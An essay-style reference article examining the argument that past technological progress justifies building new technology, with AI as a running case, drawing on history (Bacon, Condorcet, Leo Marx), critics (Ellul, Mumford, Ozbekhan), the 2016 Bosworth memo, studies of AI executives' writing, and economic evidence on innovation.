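# The assumption that technological progress is good, and its use to justify building new technology

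## What the assumption is and how it works as an argument

The assumption that technological progress is good is the belief that new machines and techniques have, on the whole, made human life better and will continue to do so. Many engineers, investors and officials hold this view of history, and some also use it to defend particular projects. For example, a company selling a new kind of machine may point to vaccines, electric light and the washing machine, and suggest that its own product will do similar good. Critics of this defence doubt that past benefits show anything about the new machine, though they seldom deny that vaccines did good. Some also suspect that its builders would have gone ahead whatever the historical record showed, because the work absorbed them. The debate is old, but much of it now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers promise large benefits from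 systems that several of them also describe as dangerous.

Written out, the defence has four lines:

1. Technology has made life better.
2. This is a new technology.
3. So it will make life better.
4. So we should build it.

Few people state all four lines of the argument. A speaker usually states the first and names the product, and the audience fills in the rest. Someone who finds the whole argument convincing holds a presumption in favour of building, the view that people should assume a new technology will do good unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption matters most when people know little about the technology, because objectors then have to prove their case with little evidence available.

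### Four claims in one argument

The chain joins a claim about history, a forecast, a claim about causes and a moral principle, and these need different kinds of support.

The historical claim is that past technology did good overall. Statistics on child deaths, hunger or income settle only part of it, because anyone who says that technology "made life better" has also chosen what to count. The philosopher Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, separates three things that any optimist has to supply: the facts, the values by which to judge them, and the judgement that, by those values, the good prevails over the bad. Two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about the values. Most such disagreements are milder than that of the biologist David Graber, whom The Roots of Progress quotes in *What is progress?*, an essay that defends the idea of progress. Graber valued wild nature for its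 own sake and called humans a plague on the Earth, so longer human lives would not have changed his mind.

The predictive claim is that the next technology will do good too. Danaher points out that optimism about the present need not entail optimism about the future, and that many writers who celebrate the past record also call it fragile. Technology can be good on average and still include harmful products such as leaded petrol. A builder who cites the average to justify a new machine therefore needs some reason to think that it resembles the successes.

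Such reasons are hard to find. Danaher reports Michael Keary's criticism that some climate models assumed technology would improve smoothly, when past improvement came in bursts and owed a good deal to luck. Danaher answers that not knowing how technology will develop counts against pessimists as much as optimists. That seems right, but it does not help the builder much. If nobody can forecast the effects, line 3 has no support, and the argument depends entirely on the presumption in favour of building.

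The assumption also includes a causal claim, that the technology itself brings the good, and the laws, habits and institutions around it do not. Danaher thinks this is false as it stands. He argues that a society that hopes for a good future needs systems for generating ideas, for selecting among them and for turning the selected ones into working things. Markets select what is profitable, democracies what the majority prefers, and scientific institutions what other researchers can replicate and approve. None of them selects specifically for what makes life go well, though he allows that what they select may roughly correlate with it. He concludes that machines and institutions are both necessary and that neither is sufficient. If he is right, the historical record shows what technologies did together with the institutions around them, so it gives much weaker support to building something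 for which no such institutions exist yet.

The moral claim is that expected good makes building permissible. It is easy to miss because line 4 sounds like a restatement of line 3. Danaher's argument shows the gap between the two lines, because it concludes that optimism about technology is the correct stance, and someone can hold that stance without deciding to build anything. A surgeon who rightly expects an operation to help still needs the patient's consent. Similarly, a developer who rightly expects benefits may still owe an answer to the people who would bear the risk, or to someone who knows a safer way to get the same benefit.

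### The motor car

The car shows how someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Suppose a person thinks the world is better overall for having cars. She values the travel, the trade and the ambulances, and she can point out that driving has become much safer. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 review by the CDC, the United States' public health agency, reports that Americans drove ten times as many miles in the late 1990s as in the mid-1920s, while deaths fell from 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives a rate of 1.38 for 2023, although that is 15% higher than in 2019.

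Even this depends on the measure. PBS, the American public broadcaster, notes that traffic deaths per 100,000 people were almost exactly the same in 1997 as in 1921. Each mile had become about ten times safer, but people drove so many more miles that the two changes roughly cancelled out. Whether that counts as progress depends on how much the extra miles were worth. Our driver thinks they were worth a lot, so she accepts the historical claim.

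She can still reject the forecast. A flying car would also be a new vehicle, and it could fall on people who never chose to ride in one. The accident figures since 1925 don't help predict how often that would happen.

She can also reject the causal claim. The CDC gives much of the credit for safer driving to two 1966 laws that let the federal government set standards for vehicles and roads. Carmakers then added head rests, shatter-resistant windshields, energy-absorbing steering wheels and safety belts, and roads got guardrails and barriers between lanes. Safety belts saved few people until laws required their use. In 1981, long after manufacturers had begun fitting belts, only about 11% of Americans wore them. Use began to climb after 1984, when states started to pass laws requiring it, and reached 68% by 1997. Where police could stop a car simply because someone in it was unbelted, death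 rates fell by between 13% and 46%.

The laws explain only part of the fall in deaths per mile. Most of it came before 1966, and PBS attributes the long decline partly to steadily better brakes, lights, steering and tyres. A public health agency writing about public health achievements may also be inclined to favour public health's role. Engineering and regulation both contributed, but how much each did is an open question for historians of the car.

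The moral claim is also separate. Someone can be glad that cars exist and still think that manufacturers should not have sold them for decades without protections they were later required to fit. The CDC reported that pedestrians made up 13% of traffic deaths in 1997, and the benefit drivers expected from driving does not determine what they owed to pedestrians.

### Two meanings of "progress"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from using "progress" in two senses, which logicians call equivocation. A shorter version of the argument is that progress is good, this invention is progress, and so this invention is good. The first premise seems obvious when "progress" means improvement, and the second seems obvious when it means that people can now do something they could not do before. If the word has the same meaning in both premises, one of them is no longer obvious.

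The Roots of Progress names the two meanings. "Progress in capabilities" is growth in our ability to do whatever we decide to do, and it covers science, technology, wealth and organisation. "Progress in outcomes" is movement towards what is ultimately valuable, which for a humanist means human well-being. A program that writes software twice as fast as last year's is progress in capabilities, but whether it is also progress in outcomes depends partly on what people write with it.

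According to the essay, talk of progress in general connects the two by assuming that growing capabilities lead, on the whole, to better outcomes. Adding that premise removes the equivocation from the short argument but also weakens it, because "on the whole" leaves room for exceptions and the new invention may be one of them. The essay accepts this, concluding that progress is not automatically good, that people have to steer it, and that technology in an evil social system can do more harm than good. So one can believe firmly in progress and still want to see evidence about the case at hand.

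The slip is easy to make because the word "progress" already implies approval. The essay contrasts it with "growth", which everyone agrees economies do and some people oppose. Hardly anyone says they oppose progress; opponents put the word in quotation marks instead. Calling a machine progress therefore means praising it before anyone has looked at what it does.

### Motive, stated reason and justifying reason

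Much of the criticism of the argument concerns the people who make it, and conflates two kinds of reason that philosophers distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes a motivating reason, for which a person acts, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of it and may also be why she introduces it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

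Public argument adds a third item, the reason a person gives to others. The corrupt minister would presumably cite obesity, which would misstate her motive but still be a good reason for the tax.

Builders of technology can be in the same position. An engineer may work on a program that reads medical scans because she finds the problem fascinating, or what Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, called "technically sweet". Her company may announce that the program will save lives. Actually saving lives, at a cost and risk that patients have grounds to accept, would justify the work. If the company decided to build the program for other reasons and only later settled on saving lives as the reason, that reason is an after-the-fact justification. The claim that the program will save lives may still be true. The engineer's enjoyment does not refute it, just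 as a sincere wish to save lives would not make a useless program work.

Motives still matter, because outsiders often have to rely on what builders tell them about risks and benefits. A person who badly wants to continue a project may not judge either well.

*The Techno-Pro Attitude*, a short essay by the computer scientist and philosopher Robin Hill, shows how hard it can be to find the justifying reason behind a confidently stated one. Hill tried to reconstruct the premises that would lead technology executives to say that their products are good and belong out in the world. The first premises were that there is some lack nobody had noticed, that any lack is a problem, and that any problem needs fixing. The argument then needed a quality that makes a technology worth adopting and that the company's technology has. Hill tried "smarter" and "more efficient" and found neither convincing.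 Hill also considered the premise that the important social improvements lie further along technology's current path, which comes close to the predictive claim, but did not think this captured the executives' conviction either.

Hill then turns from arguments to actions, using the philosopher Donald Davidson's analysis of a reason for acting as a belief joined to a "pro-attitude", which is roughly a desire. Hill thinks that in this case the desire comes first and the reasoning follows. This suggests a way to read the executives but provides little evidence about them. It starts from two remarks, one of them a journalist's paraphrase, and failing to find a convincing premise does not prove that the speakers lack one. Hill calls the result modest and leaves the question of where the attitude comes from to psychology.

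### Powerful AI and the main positions

Three terms come up often when the argument is about AI. Powerful AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work and can act on its own, for instance by completing a research project without a person directing each step. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds any human at such work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is a problem because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system may learn something other than what they meant to teach.

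An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. The two meanings of progress can differ most when the risk is existential. A powerful AI system that nobody had managed to align could be the greatest advance in capabilities ever made and still lead to disastrous outcomes.

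Many people in this debate hold more than one position. Techno-optimists believe that technology does more good than harm, or that people can make it do so. The boldest, including the investor Marc Andreessen in a 2023 manifesto, adopt the presumption in favour of building. Danaher defends a modest optimism, in which a good future is possible but depends on people choosing worthwhile goals and creating the institutions to reach them. Critics of the industry argue that developers build first, out of curiosity, ambition or a desire for money, and find the social benefit later.

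Supporters of differential technological development want to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones. Others hold that powerful AI is so unlike earlier inventions that we can learn little about it from the past record, and their opponents reply that people have said this about new machines before. Those who fear an existential risk often favour pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Some object that people would die of diseases that a faster AI programme might have cured. Some developers rely on the inevitability argument, which holds that somebody will build the technology anyway, so one company's or one country's refusal would change very little.

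## How technological progress came to be seen as good in itself

People built mills, clocks and printing presses for centuries without believing that new machines automatically make life better. Early advocates of that belief usually said what they wanted the machines for, but later ones did so less often. This change matters because someone who treats new technology as good in itself doesn't have to show that a particular machine serves any further purpose.

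### Bacon, Condorcet and Leo Marx

In *New Atlantis* (1627), the English lawyer and philosopher Francis Bacon gave an early description of a society organised around invention. Sailors lost in the Pacific reach an island where a college of investigators, Salomon's House, makes new medicines, sends boats under water and has some ability to fly. One of its members tells the visitors that the college exists to discover causes and extend human power to "the effecting of all things possible".

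Bacon saw that people might turn new powers to bad ends, and he trusted piety and the discretion of experts to deal with the problem. The investigators in his *New Atlantis* seek "the effecting of all things possible," but they also meet to decide which discoveries to publish, and they swear an oath to hide the rest, some of them even from the state. Bacon had already addressed the danger of misuse in *Novum Organum* (1620), where he answered that humanity should recover its command over nature, and that sound reason and true religion would govern how people used it.

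The French mathematician Condorcet wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from the revolutionary government, and died in prison before it was published in 1795. He divided history into ten stages, the last still to come. He hoped this last stage would bring equality between nations, more equality within each of them, and the improvement of human beings themselves. He thought better tools would help by letting people grow more food on the same land, and that schools, equal rights for women, and insurance schemes based on the mathematics of probability would help too.

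Condorcet also asked whether a growing population would eventually outrun its food supply. He answered that by then people would have fewer children, because they would understand that their duty to those not yet born was to give them happiness and not merely existence. This answer works only if moral understanding keeps up with technical skill, and Condorcet thought the same growth of reason would produce both. His case is stronger for knowledge, which each generation can learn from the last one's books, than for morals, which don't obviously accumulate that way.

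In "Does Improved Technology Mean Progress?" (1987), the American historian Leo Marx argued that thinkers of Condorcet's time, including Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson, had valued machines as a means to a political end, a society free of kings and inherited privilege. Jefferson was willing to forgo machinery for that end. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he urged Americans to leave manufacturing in Europe because he feared that a mass of dependent factory workers would corrupt the republic. He thought avoiding that was worth the cost of shipping goods across the Atlantic, but changed his mind after war interrupted the trade.

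According to Marx, people lost sight of the political end during the nineteenth century. Earlier speakers had presented railways and steamships as a means to progress, but these inventions were so impressive that speakers began to present them as progress itself. The Frailest Thing's *Leo Marx on the Sources of our Technological Pessimism* (2011) quotes a later essay in which Marx described people coming to regard better technology "as the basis and the measure of" a society's progress. He called this outlook technocratic. Henry David Thoreau had complained of it at the time in *Walden* (1854), calling modern inventions "improved means to an unimproved end".

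Treating machines as the measure of progress, rather than a means to it, is the older form of confusing progress in capabilities with progress in outcomes. A faster locomotive then counts as progress whatever it carries and whoever pays for it. People who see machines as a means can still ask whether the locomotive has improved outcomes.

Marx's dates are probably too neat. Bacon's investigators already wanted power over nature without any obvious limit, and many twentieth-century engineers could say exactly what their dams were for. Both outlooks seem to have existed throughout, with the balance shifting from one to the other. Marx also worked mainly from writers, orators and artists, whose views are weak evidence of what mill workers thought of the looms. But his answer to the question in his title was moderate. He concluded that improved technology can mean progress if people first say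 what they want to progress towards.

### When "innovation" was an accusation

The meaning of the word "innovation" also changed, a history that the Canadian scholar Benoît Godin spent years documenting. The Latin Bible of the fourth century used the related verb for spiritual renewal. "Innovation" became an insult with the Reformation, when rulers wanted to stop their subjects from altering religion on their own account. According to Godin (2020), in *Innovation*, Henry VIII's letters of the 1530s repeatedly instructed councillors and ambassadors that the king would not tolerate innovation. In 1548 his son Edward VI issued *A Proclamation Against Those that Do Innouate*, which set out punishments for offenders and which Godin calls the first royal injunction of its kind. Neither king used the word for the changes he was making to the English church at the time.

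The word then spread to politics, where it was used against puritans and republicans. In an interview printed as *Innovation* (2016), Godin called it "the secularised term for heresy" and said that no republican or socialist ever thought of calling himself an innovator. Godin's *Representation of Innovation in Seventeenth-Century England* found that students of nature shared the prejudice. Bacon was more tolerant of innovation than most. His essay "Of Innovations" (1625) compares new things to newborn animals, which are ugly at first, and calls time "the greatest innovator", but it advises governments not to experiment unless the need is urgent or the benefit clear.

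Godin dates the recovery of innovation's reputation only loosely. *Innovation after the French Revolution* (Godin, 2013) places it after 1789, when people began to see innovation as a tool for social and political goals and, later, economic ones. According to the abstract of *The English Reformation and the Invention of Innovation, 1548–1649* (2022), the word gained its prestige only in the twentieth century, through economics and technology. Both dates could be right if the change began among reformers and took more than a century to spread widely.

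People before 1789 could value new machines, but they used other words for them, such as "invention" and "improvement". Salomon's House put up a statue to the inventor for every valuable invention. Godin's history shows that the burden of proof can shift without anyone having won an argument. In 1548 an "innovator" had to defend himself before he had done any harm, whereas today the person who opposes an innovation is expected to explain why. A modern audience's liking for change is as poor a reason to approve a new practice as a king's dislike of change was to condemn one.

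### Chicago in 1933 and Washington in 1945

The motto of the 1933 world's fair in Chicago, "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms", summed up the technocratic outlook. The guidebook explained that people adapt to new things or let new things mould them. The fair, called A Century of Progress, opened when about a quarter of American workers had no job, and its organisers had good reason to reassure visitors about industry. A publicity slogan is weak evidence of what Americans believed, but the organisers evidently expected "Man Conforms" to attract visitors. Sixty years later the design writer Don Norman reversed the motto, arguing that people should propose, science should study and technology should conform.

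Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had run the United States' wartime research office, made a far more careful case in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report he sent to President Truman in July 1945. It argued that the country needed new knowledge for its health, jobs and defence, and gave penicillin and radar as examples. According to the report, such knowledge comes from basic research, which scientists do without a practical end in view. Companies did too little of it because commercial pressure kept them on practical problems, and America could no longer rely on a ruined Europe for it. The report concluded that the government should pay for basic research and let scientists choose their own subjects.

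Bush wrote that science was no cure-all and could serve the nation only as one member of a team. But he gave curiosity a public role it had lacked. He argued that scientific progress comes from "the free play of free intellects", so a physicist who pursues a problem because it fascinates her may be doing just what the public should want. This is a serious answer to anyone who thinks a builder's enjoyment discredits the work.

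This answer applies to research as a whole, however, and not to any one line of inquiry, because Bush expected most lines to lead nowhere useful and a few to make up for the rest. He was also defending the discovery of knowledge, and companies, doctors or officials normally have time to decide what to do with a discovery before it becomes a product. There may be no such time when the same people follow their curiosity and release the result.

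Vannevar Bush's rivals objected to the freedom he wanted for scientists. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia proposed a foundation that would direct research towards social needs and keep the resulting patents in public hands. The National Science Foundation that Congress set up in 1950 was closer to Bush's plan than to Kilgore's, although Congress let the president appoint its director.

### Dissenters

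Georges Sorel, a French engineer who became a social theorist, attacked the belief in progress, and Condorcet's version of it in particular, in *The Illusions of Progress* (1908). He traced the belief to the rising middle class of the eighteenth century, the officials, lawyers and financiers who would soon govern France. He argued that it suited them because it made history appear to lead up to their own success and let them enjoy the present without worrying much about the future. He did think that improvement in the techniques of production was real.

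A belief that serves the interests of a social class may still be true, just as a builder's argument may be true whatever the builder's motives. But it deserves a closer check when the people repeating it are the ones who gain from it.

The American critic Lewis Mumford questioned the evidence for progress. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934) he pointed out that anyone can demonstrate progress by choosing a bad enough starting point. German miners in the sixteenth century often worked eight-hour shifts, so a historian who compared them with nineteenth-century miners would find no progress. The same objection applies to any chart of improvement, though a long enough series of figures partly answers it. By 1964 Mumford was worried about the conditions attached to the benefits of technology. In an essay on authoritarian technology he called modern abundance a "magnificent bribe", in which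 people may have everything the system produces as long as they ask for nothing else.

Mumford thought the clock, not the steam engine, was the key machine of the industrial age, because it led people to eat at set hours rather than when they were hungry. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul also saw the clock as the model machine, according to *Technology*, a chapter on whether technology is our master or our servant. Ellul studied what he called technique, meaning every method that people have reasoned out and chosen for its efficiency, whether in a factory, an office or a school. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he argued that such methods spread because of how people compare them. Once two methods have been measured and one is faster, people still appear to choose between them, but they mostly accept the result of the measurement, and a manager who prefers the slower method will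 lose to a competitor who doesn't.

In *The Technological System*, Ellul added that technology had stopped being a set of tools and become the environment people live in. In his account, it uses up the natural world and breaks it apart, much as suburbs take over the countryside around a city. If he is right, asking whether a machine serves our purposes is not an independent test of its worth, because we form those purposes in a world that earlier machines have made.

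Hasan Ozbekhan gave the complaint its most quoted form in his 1967 paper *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*. He was a planner at the System Development Corporation, a Californian computing firm that did a great deal of military work. Philosophers usually say that "ought" implies "can", since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan reversed this to describe a society that does things because it has found them feasible. He wanted planners to settle the norms first and then judge what is feasible in the light of them, which, according to the paper's abstract, would free policy from "expediency". The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm made much the same charge a year later in *The Revolution of Hope*, with moon travel and nuclear weapons as his examples.

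"We can, so we ought" is not a valid inference, but it partly describes how societies behave. Supersonic airliners were feasible by 1969, when Concorde flew, yet in 1971 the United States Congress stopped funding an American one after objections to its cost and noise. Ellul could reply that the aircraft was abandoned because it was inefficient, as his account of technique would predict. But if he may count every abandoned project as inefficient, it is hard to see what would prove him wrong. Ozbekhan's claim is easier to apply to a particular decision, because one can check whether anyone stated the purpose before the feasibility study or only afterwards.

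### The Facebook memo

A memo by Andrew Bosworth, then a vice-president at Facebook, is a good place to look for that step. Bosworth posted it for his colleagues on 18 June 2016 under the title "The Ugly", just after a Chicago man, Antonio Perkins, was shot dead while streaming live on Facebook. BuzzFeed News obtained the memo nearly two years later, and The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) reprinted it in full.

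"We connect people," Bosworth wrote. He said this can be good if people make it positive, as when someone finds love or a person close to suicide survives, but bad if they make it negative, as when bullying leads to a death or terrorists plan an attack with Facebook's tools. In these examples, the value of connection depends on what people do with it. He then dropped that condition, writing that the company believed in connecting people so deeply that anything that connected more of them more often was "*de facto* good". He added that this was perhaps the only area in which the company's metrics told "the true story".

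Bosworth concluded that all the company's work on growth was justified, including its "questionable contact importing practices", the wording that helped keep users searchable by their friends, and whatever it might one day have to do in China. He denied that the share price had anything to do with it. He also told colleagues who were proud of their products that the best products don't win, and that growth tactics had given them the chance to do great work.

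In a single page, Bosworth moved from treating connection as a means to love and friendship to treating it as the measure by which the company judges itself, which is close to the change that Leo Marx described. Because he granted that connecting people sometimes leads to deaths, he needed a reason to think that the good outweighed the harm. He estimated neither, and he did not say what, if anything, growth could not justify.

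The memo leaked on 29 March 2018, while Facebook was already under attack over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Bosworth answered on Twitter that he did not agree with the post and "didn't agree with it even when I wrote it". According to Engadget's *Leaked Facebook memo* (2018), he said he had wanted to raise issues that deserved more discussion inside the company, which meant considering even bad ideas, if only to eliminate them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called him a talented leader who says provocative things, and said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with this one. "We've never believed the ends justify the means," he said. He added that connecting people was not enough by itself, and that the company had changed its mission the year before to bring them closer together.

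A former employee gave this version some support by telling BuzzFeed that the post was among Bosworth's least popular. But nothing in the text marks it as an exercise, and both men were speaking during a scandal. When Facebook named Bosworth its technology chief, *Meet Facebook's new tech chief Andrew 'Boz' Bosworth* (Vanian, 2021) still described the memo as a defence of the growth-at-all-costs style that Zuckerberg himself had championed. Outsiders cannot establish what Bosworth believed in 2016. The argument was probably familiar at Facebook, though, because even a provocation has to be recognisable to the people it is meant to provoke. Zuckerberg's reply also restored a purpose that the memo had left out, and that more connections might or might not serve.

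### The story of progress in AI

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked in the writing of AI leaders for what he calls the techno-supremacy doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He listed 19 people with power over AI, mostly chief executives, technology chiefs and investors. In March 2025, he searched for texts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017, and found 32 book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts. He kept two texts each from the seven authors who had written most about the subject, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Marc Andreessen.

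He then labelled individual sentences. Some labels count towards the doctrine, such as presenting technology as the engine of progress or promising a near-perfect future. Others count against it, such as admitting a risk or proposing a remedy that is not technological. He converted the counts to a rate per 1,000 words and gave each label a weight of one or two. If P is a text's total for the doctrine and N its total against, then

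adherence = P − N

balance = min(P, N) / (P + N)

In his worked example, P is 10 and N is 5. The text has an adherence of 5, so it leans towards the doctrine. Its balance is one third, where one half would mean both sides had equal weight.

The typical text among the 14 leaned moderately towards the doctrine that technological progress is good, but they varied widely. Andreessen's two texts supported it in extreme, one-sided terms, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy leaned strongly against it. Ten of the texts combined a promised near-utopia with the claim that technology drives progress. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024) is the main example. It sums up human history as thousands of years of "compounding scientific discovery and technological progress" that ended in computer chips and AI. Condorcet's last stage also promised a better life for everyone, but much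 of it was about schools, rights and insurance.

The investor Hemant Taneja published a book with Kevin Maney in 2022. Technology has often been great, they write, "But now it must also be good." Here they distinguish what technology can do from whether its results are good. They then lose that distinction by saying, without much argument, that investing for profit and investing for social benefit have become the same thing.

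Pérez-Urbina found that in 13 of 14 texts the author raised a concern and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The exception, Andreessen's manifesto, raised no concerns. The scoring accounts for some of this result. Proposing a technological remedy adds two points for the doctrine, and proposing any other remedy adds two points against it. An article recommending safety belts would therefore score for the doctrine, and one recommending a law to make people wear them would score against it, although drivers needed both. Rebutting a concern also adds a point for the doctrine, whether or not the rebuttal is correct. The scores therefore measure whether a text favours technology, but they can't show that its trust in technology is excessive, as the doctrine's name assumes.

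The evidence for a change over time is also thin. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, including Pichai and the investor Vinod Khosla, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft scored lower after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Pérez-Urbina links the general rise to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and rivalry with China. He acknowledges that, with two texts per person, a difference in audience could produce the same pattern. He also excluded speeches and short posts, which left out Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

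The other study, *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), compares one manifesto from each of three rival camps: Andreessen's, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI does to marginalised people now. It asks the same questions of each text, about what future to hope for, who gains and loses, where AI fits in the history of technology, and how much choice people have.

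Andreessen treats growth as the source of everything good and technology as the only unlimited source of growth. MIRI accepts that AI could do great good if someone aligned it, but wants governments to halt or strictly control its development until then. DAIR wants the right to refuse a harmful system even when it is technically feasible, which almost directly answers Ozbekhan's complaint. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat the path of technology as fixed in advance. That claim doesn't fit well with their own account of DAIR, in which DAIR thinks people can reshape or reject AI. Their sample is also small, with one text per camp, and they describe the result as a snapshot. But they cite broader work by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that governments as well as people who sell AI treat it as inevitable. Official policy papers from China, the United States, France and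 Germany all present it that way.

Neither method can establish why anyone wrote what they did. Pérez-Urbina calls his scores rough guides, not objective measures of a person's beliefs, and he allows that executives may hold the doctrine without being aware of it. He is less cautious when he infers that 18 of his 19 subjects had parted from the safety camp because they did not sign a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, since people decline to sign letters for many reasons. The same essay on progress might come from an executive who believes every word of it, one who is courting investors, or one who has gradually come to believe what investors like to hear. To tell them apart, Pérez-Urbina recommends interviewing executives and checking their public statements against what their companies lobby for, build and spend money on.

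## The case for presuming that new technology does good

Much of the historical record that executives appeal to is as good as they say, and anyone can check it. People who presume in favour of building new technology start from that record. They then argue that the world gets too little innovation, and that requiring inventors to prove safety in advance leads to deaths that nobody counts.

### Longer lives and less poverty

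In almost every past society that historians and archaeologists have evidence for, about half of all children died before they grew up. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) gives figures of 40% for Sweden between 1750 and 1780, about half for Bavaria at the same time, and an average of 49% across 17 hunter-gatherer societies. The records are patchy, but slow population growth supports the estimate. Couples typically had more than four children and the population still barely grew, so a large share of those children must have died before having any of their own. By 1950 the worldwide figure was one in four. It is now about 4%, and it has fallen in every country.

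Parents in earlier centuries also wanted their children to live, and healers tried hard to help them. Yet for almost two thousand years, bloodletting was the operation European surgeons performed most often, and it harmed patients. Techno-optimists conclude that good intentions achieved very little until people knew what worked.

People of all ages now live longer. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* puts the world average at 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023. Poverty fell later. In *Global extreme poverty*, Moatsos used the prices of basic goods to estimate how many people could not meet their basic needs. From 1820 to 1955, more than half of humanity could not. That share had halved by 2001 and halved again by 2014.

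The poverty figures are the most disputed of the three. Hickel, in *Extreme poverty isn’t natural, it’s created*, objects that older estimates based on national income exaggerate how poor people used to be. One such series has about 40% of Americans in extreme poverty in 1820, while the economist Robert Allen, working from what people consumed, puts the figure close to zero. Moatsos's method avoids some of this problem. He also finds less poverty in the nineteenth century and more in the recent past than scholars had thought, so the fall is real but smaller than the older series suggest. The extreme poverty line is also very low. The World Bank now sets it at $3 a day, much less than a healthy diet costs, according to Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty*.

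Researchers disagree about how much of all this to credit to technology. The economist Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that extra machinery and other capital explained only about an eighth of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. He attributed the rest to "technical change", but he measured that as whatever growth was left over, so it also included better schooling and management. The economist Moses Abramovitz called such leftovers a measure of our ignorance.

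In a 1975 paper, the demographer Samuel Preston compared life expectancy in the 1930s and the 1960s among countries at the same level of income. He attributed only 10% to 25% of the worldwide gain to rising incomes. Most of the rest came from things that helped poor countries without making them richer, such as vaccines, insecticides and knowledge of hygiene. Shattock and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Lancet* that vaccination alone accounts for 40% of the fall in infant mortality since 1974, using a model because nobody can observe a world without vaccines.

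Some of these estimates have not held up well. Cutler and Miller (2005) credited water filtration and chlorination with nearly half of the fall in death rates in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) re-examined the question and found that neither measure had contributed substantially. Our World in Data attributes longer lives to medicine, public health and living standards without estimating how much each contributed.

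Most of the gain in child survival would probably have been impossible without new techniques, though we can't safely give a percentage. The children who still die young often lack techniques that already exist. According to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, most of them from causes that cheap and proven measures can prevent. The decline in child mortality has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. A techno-optimist can answer that each of those measures was once an invention, and that a vaccine that needs no refrigerator would reach more villages. That is true, but more clinics and fewer wars would also help vaccines reach those villages.

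### Why inventors keep so little of what they create

Inventors seem to keep only a small share of the benefits of new technology, so they may lack the incentive to produce enough of it. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can hold its price and keep the saving, but once rivals copy the method they push the price down, and customers get the saving instead. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated the innovators' share by comparing profits with productivity growth in American business between 1948 and 2001. He concluded that innovators at first keep about 7% of the value they create and that their profits then shrink by about a fifth each year, which leaves them with about 2.2% over the life of an innovation.

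Suppose a new process would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $100 million to society. If the inventor received 2.2% of that value, the average Nordhaus estimated, they would earn $2.2 million. That wouldn't cover the development cost, so nobody would develop the process. Economists infer that many worthwhile inventions never appear.

The economist Matt Clancy makes a similar argument about science on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He assumes that each dollar spent on science brings $70 of social value, and that the world spends about $360 billion a year on it. If somebody found a way to make science 10% more effective for $1 billion a year, a number he says he made up, the gain would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year.

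The 2025 Nobel prize in economics went to three scholars who explain why growth of this kind can continue. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who received half the prize, argues that inventions before the industrial revolution tended not to lead to further advances. People knew that a technique worked but not why, so they couldn't improve it systematically. Growth became self-sustaining when scientists could explain techniques, skilled craftsmen could build what the scientists described, and society tolerated the disruption. Techno-optimists often stress the last condition because established interests have always had reasons to block rivals' inventions.

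Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical model of "creative destruction" that they published in 1992. In the model, firms pay for research in the hope of a temporary monopoly, which lasts until somebody else's better product destroys it. Average growth is

growth = λ × n × ln γ

where *n* is the amount of research, λ is how often a unit of research succeeds, and γ is the factor by which each success multiplies productivity. If successes come once a decade and each raises productivity by 20%, growth averages 0.1 × ln 1.2, or about 1.8% a year.

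In the model, firms can do too much research as well as too little. Later inventors build on a firm's success without paying for it, which gives firms too little reason to do research. But a firm also profits by taking business from the previous leader, and society does not gain those profits. This "business stealing" can lead to too much research. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) found that the first was clearly larger among American firms, and estimated that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm.

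This is good evidence for spending more on research in general, but weaker evidence for waiving the rules on a particular product. Productivity figures leave out most pollution and injury, and a company that keeps a fiftieth of the benefit may also pay for only a small part of the harm. Averages also don't show who gained from past machines. And a small share of an enormous market can attract plenty of investors, as the money now going into AI shows.

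### Uses that nobody foresaw

A committee that approves inventions in advance can only weigh the uses someone has thought of. Penicillin came from a stray mould, and Clancy notes that Teflon came from work on better refrigerators. Makers of video games wanted chips that could do many calculations at once, and those chips later made large language models practical. Defenders of the presumption conclude from such cases that society learns more by letting people try things and keeping what works than by asking experts to predict the results.

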